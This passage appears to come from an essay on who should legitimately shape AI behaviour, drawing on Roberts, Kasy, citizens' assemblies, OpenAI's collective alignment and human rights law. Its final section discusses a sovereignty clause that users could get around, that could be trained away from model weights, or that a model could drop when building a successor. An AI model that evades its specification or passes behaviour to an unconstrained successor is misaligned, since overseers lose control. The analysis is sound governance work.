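Roberts (2024), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that digital sovereignty should mean legitimate control, whereas many writers use the term for control of any kind. His example is the Covid contact-tracing apps of 2020. Apple and Google designed their system so that health authorities couldn't build central databases of infections. Britain and Germany accepted this after their own efforts ran into trouble, while France built a separate app. Defining sovereignty as control lets writers describe who got their way, but leaves out whether two companies should have been making health policy.

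Roberts describes two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the public's part in a decision, for example through elections or rules that let people hold the decision-maker to account. Output legitimacy comes from results that meet public needs. He finds that the big technology companies have a great deal of control over AI but little input legitimacy and doubtful output legitimacy, and he calls them "quasi-sovereigns". He doesn't accept that users consent by agreeing to the terms of service, because many have no good alternative and some of the people affected aren't users at all.

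The Estonian ministry has a good claim to input legitimacy, because voters chose the parliament it answers to and anyone can read the curriculum. It should also publish the tutor's standing instructions, because voters couldn't judge how it had used its authority if they were secret. It could support its claim to output legitimacy by showing that pupils learn more.

An unelected ruler has to justify his authority mainly by what his government delivers. Roberts accepts that authoritarian governments may do this, but he notes that results such as prosperity are hard to measure and easy to manipulate. A chatbot that leaves out criticism makes results even harder to judge, because criticism is one way people learn that a hospital is failing or a minister is stealing. A ruler who required this would be claiming support on the basis of results while hiding evidence about them. His government would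 have a better claim if it asked for a chatbot that speaks the local dialect fluently or gives accurate advice on vaccines.

Roberts offers his approach as a way to compare claims, not to decide between them. The result is awkward when a foreign company refuses the ruler's request. The company has no mandate from the population, but that doesn't give the ruler one, and people in the country may still be better off if the company refuses.

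### Kasy on the people affected

In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, the economist Kasy (2025) argues that the fiercest disputes over AI arise because people disagree about what a system should maximise, even when it works as intended. In practice, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the system's objective. Kasy wants the people affected by an AI system's decisions to have a say in that choice.

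He doesn't think individual consent can serve this purpose. Suppose patients share their records with a health insurer under strict privacy protection. The insurer can still learn which publicly visible traits predict a disease, and then refuse cover to everyone who has those traits, including people who shared nothing. Similarly, parents can withhold their child's data from a school's AI tutor, but the provider can train the tutor on other children's data and the school can still use it to teach their child.

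Kasy's principle would require the Estonian government to consult people who can't vote in parliamentary elections. These include pupils, who are too young, and many Russian-speaking residents, who don't have Estonian citizenship but whose children may use the tutor. The ministry would need their views especially on the twentieth-century history that divides some families. It wouldn't have to let them rewrite the facts, but they could help decide how the tutor should respond to a pupil who has heard a different account at home.

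The ruler's request fails this test more clearly. His critics are among the people most affected by a chatbot that leaves out criticism, and the request is meant to exclude them.

The principle is harder to apply across borders. The name a popular chatbot uses for the sea between Japan and South Korea affects people in both countries, and Kasy's principle doesn't settle how much say each should have. He is also a little optimistic when he says people can debate AI because its objectives are well specified. That is true of a ranking formula, but a language model has no such formula, so citizens would probably have to debate the criteria for rating its answers, using plenty of examples.

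### Ways of asking a population

Kasy suggests two ways to give people a say. In sortition, organisers choose participants by lot, as courts choose juries, and the participants study the issue before deciding. In liquid democracy, people can vote on each question themselves or pass their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on.

Citizens' assemblies already choose their members by lot. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, reports that 40 participants in one assembly agreed on 20 proposals about AI after four days. In an accompanying survey, 57 per cent trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, 42 per cent trusted the Swiss authorities and 10 per cent trusted technology companies. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia held an assembly on digital public services for older people from April to June 2026. The assembly proposed a chatbot to answer all questions about long-term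 care, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*.

A small assembly can miss minorities. If organisers drew 40 people purely at random, a group making up 5 per cent of the population would have no member about 13 per cent of the time (0.95^40). Organisers can reserve places to prevent this. A large online consultation reaches many people, but they may not resemble the population. In September 2025 the Finnish public fund Sitra and the company Reaktor held an anonymous online discussion with nearly 6,500 participants. Citizens wrote 169 of the 194 statements published. The organisers aimed to turn the results into a rulebook for a language model in public services.

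A deliberative poll also measures how discussion changes people's views. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The organisers compared them with control groups. An education ministry could use the same design to learn whether parents still want a one-sided answer after hearing from people who disagree.

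*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but less suited to diagnosing an urgent technical problem. An assembly could therefore decide whether an AI tutor should treat euthanasia as an open question, and leave engineers to choose between a new prompt and fine-tuning to implement that decision.

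### How 1,000 people changed OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an unusually detailed attempt to put public opinion into a behaviour specification:

1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. All could read English, though they could explain their views in their own language. About a third lived in the United States.
2. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking.
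3. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
4. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec.
5. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt.

Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political persuasion aimed at individuals.

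The average could hide large national differences. If the American third of participants agreed 90 per cent of the time and everyone else 75 per cent, the overall figure would still be 80. OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can look for these differences, but the 18 other countries averaged only about 37 participants each. Even with a perfectly random sample of 37, an estimate of a country's opinion on a yes-or-no question could easily be off by 16 percentage points, which is too imprecise for an education ministry to base a policy on.

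OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It also concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough. Roberts had already criticised company consultations for being small and unrepresentative, and for focusing on values rather than the business itself. OpenAI's consultation was larger than most, but the company still chose the questions and made the final decision.

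OpenAI changed the text of the Model Spec but reported no test comparing a model before and after training on the changes. The *Collective Constitutional AI* project trained a model on principles from the American public. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes that model as performing as well as or even better than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

A later experiment, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), trained small models on ratings from panels chosen to resemble American adults. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 test questions for each of the 75 clauses in the public constitution. The panel-trained models ranked above one trained on everyone's ratings, but the judges were AI models. The panels and the constitution were also American, so an Estonian ministry would need its own. Still, these experiments suggest that developers can make training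 more representative without making the model worse.

### A constitution that keeps the losing side's text

A publicly drafted constitution can still let the majority decide everything. Beltoft and colleagues propose a national constitution for models that records disagreement. Each provision would have one of three labels:

- *Settled* provisions have no serious objection left after discussion.
- *Contested* provisions contain the main text and at least one minority version of equal standing.
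- *Underdetermined* provisions deliberately leave the decision until someone uses the model, for example because two countries' laws conflict.

A provision counts as contested only if a recognisable group still disagrees with it after informed discussion, and the disagreement is about values rather than something evidence could settle. For instance, most citizens might want an AI tutor to present assisted dying as a legitimate choice, while a religious minority wants the tutor to call it wrong. The tutor could explain both positions, or teach the minority's position in schools that the minority runs.

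Anyone could propose or challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide. Beltoft and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. Some citizens were malicious and tried to insert harmful provisions. Until they made up more than 55 per cent of the population, at least 90 per cent of adopted provisions were harmless in at least 95 per cent of runs. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats made the process almost immune to malicious citizens but left citizens with less power.

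The simulation assumes that the developers are never malicious. An unelected ruler could fill their seats with his own officials and take control of the constitution those seats are meant to protect. Even with no malicious citizens, the committee ended with an average backlog of 465 items, so a real one would need enough staff to keep up. Beltoft and colleagues didn't train a model on a constitution drafted in this way.

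They also warn of "participation washing", in which officials invite comments and then ignore them. An authoritarian government could go further and hold an assembly at which nobody dares to object. Participation can therefore add to the Estonian ministry's legitimacy, but it can't give an authoritarian government any until people can speak without fear.

### Human rights as a limit on both sides

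Freedom House wants human rights, including free expression, access to information and privacy, to guide AI policy. These rights limit what even a popular government may do. Under the UN covenant on civil and political rights, a state may restrict speech only by law and only when necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting national security or other people's reputations. A general instruction that AI systems leave out criticism of the government would fail that test.

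Estonia's curriculum is subject to legal limits too. In a 1976 case about sex education in Denmark, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that schools may teach things parents object to, but required them to teach in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and forbade indoctrination. An AI tutor that taught Estonia's account of a war and explained the evidence would probably meet that standard, but one instructed to deny that anyone disputes the account might not.

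Human rights treaties mainly create duties for states, so providers are harder to bind. The Just Security article asks companies to investigate how their products could contribute to abuses, and never to put localisation ahead of human rights. OpenAI's red lines against persecution and mass surveillance cover part of this, but the company wrote them and decides what they mean. The table compares those who could enforce human rights.

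| Possible enforcer | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National courts | Overturn a government's instructions; fine a provider or order it to change | Seldom independent under an unelected ruler; may struggle to reach a company abroad |
| European Court of Human Rights | Issue binding judgments against its 46 member states | Takes years; has no direct power over companies |
| UN Human Rights Committee | Criticise states that have joined the covenant | Cannot force a state to comply |
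| Provider | Refuse a request or leave the country | Stands to lose money; has no public mandate |
| Provider's home government | Forbid its companies to supply tools for repression | Gives a foreign government more control; may put its own interests first |

An Estonian parent could sue at home and eventually apply to the European Court of Human Rights. Someone living under the unelected ruler would depend for protection mostly on the company, or on a government in which they have no vote. The claim from self-determination is directed against this kind of dependence, but here the alternative is to leave the ruler unchecked.

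### A clause on other countries' sovereignty

Human rights protect people from their own government, but a host country may also fear that someone will use a foreign AI system against it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme case, in which rivals attack the United States first because they expect it to use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Among other measures, they propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the behaviour specifications of American models. A model that followed such a clause would, for example, refuse to help plan the overthrow of a foreign government.

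Patell and Guest think the clause could be useful as a signal of American intentions, even if people could get around it fairly easily. They are much more doubtful that it could serve as a guarantee, for several reasons:

- Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and users often find ways around their rules.
- Someone could remove the clause from the specification, and anyone with the weights could cheaply train the behaviour away.
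- A foreign government would have to verify the behaviour of every powerful model it knew about, and also be sure that no secret ones existed.
- A model that refuses to plan an attack could still do research that leads to new weapons.
- The model could help build a successor without the clause. A technique that made the clause permanent could also make bad principles permanent.

Some of these weaknesses have partial remedies. Patell and Guest suggest a public process for changing the specification, with monitoring and audits if anyone removes the clause. The American government might resist even that, since it rejected Anthropic's narrower limits on military use.

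The word "sovereignty" also needs a careful definition. An unelected ruler could argue that a model violates his country's sovereignty when it helps an exiled opposition party write a leaflet. If a clause meant to protect against foreign attack were broad enough to support him, it would stop the model from helping anyone in the world criticise him. A narrower clause could forbid help with armed force, sabotage and covert interference in elections, and expressly allow criticism. The narrower wording would still give Estonia the protection it needs.
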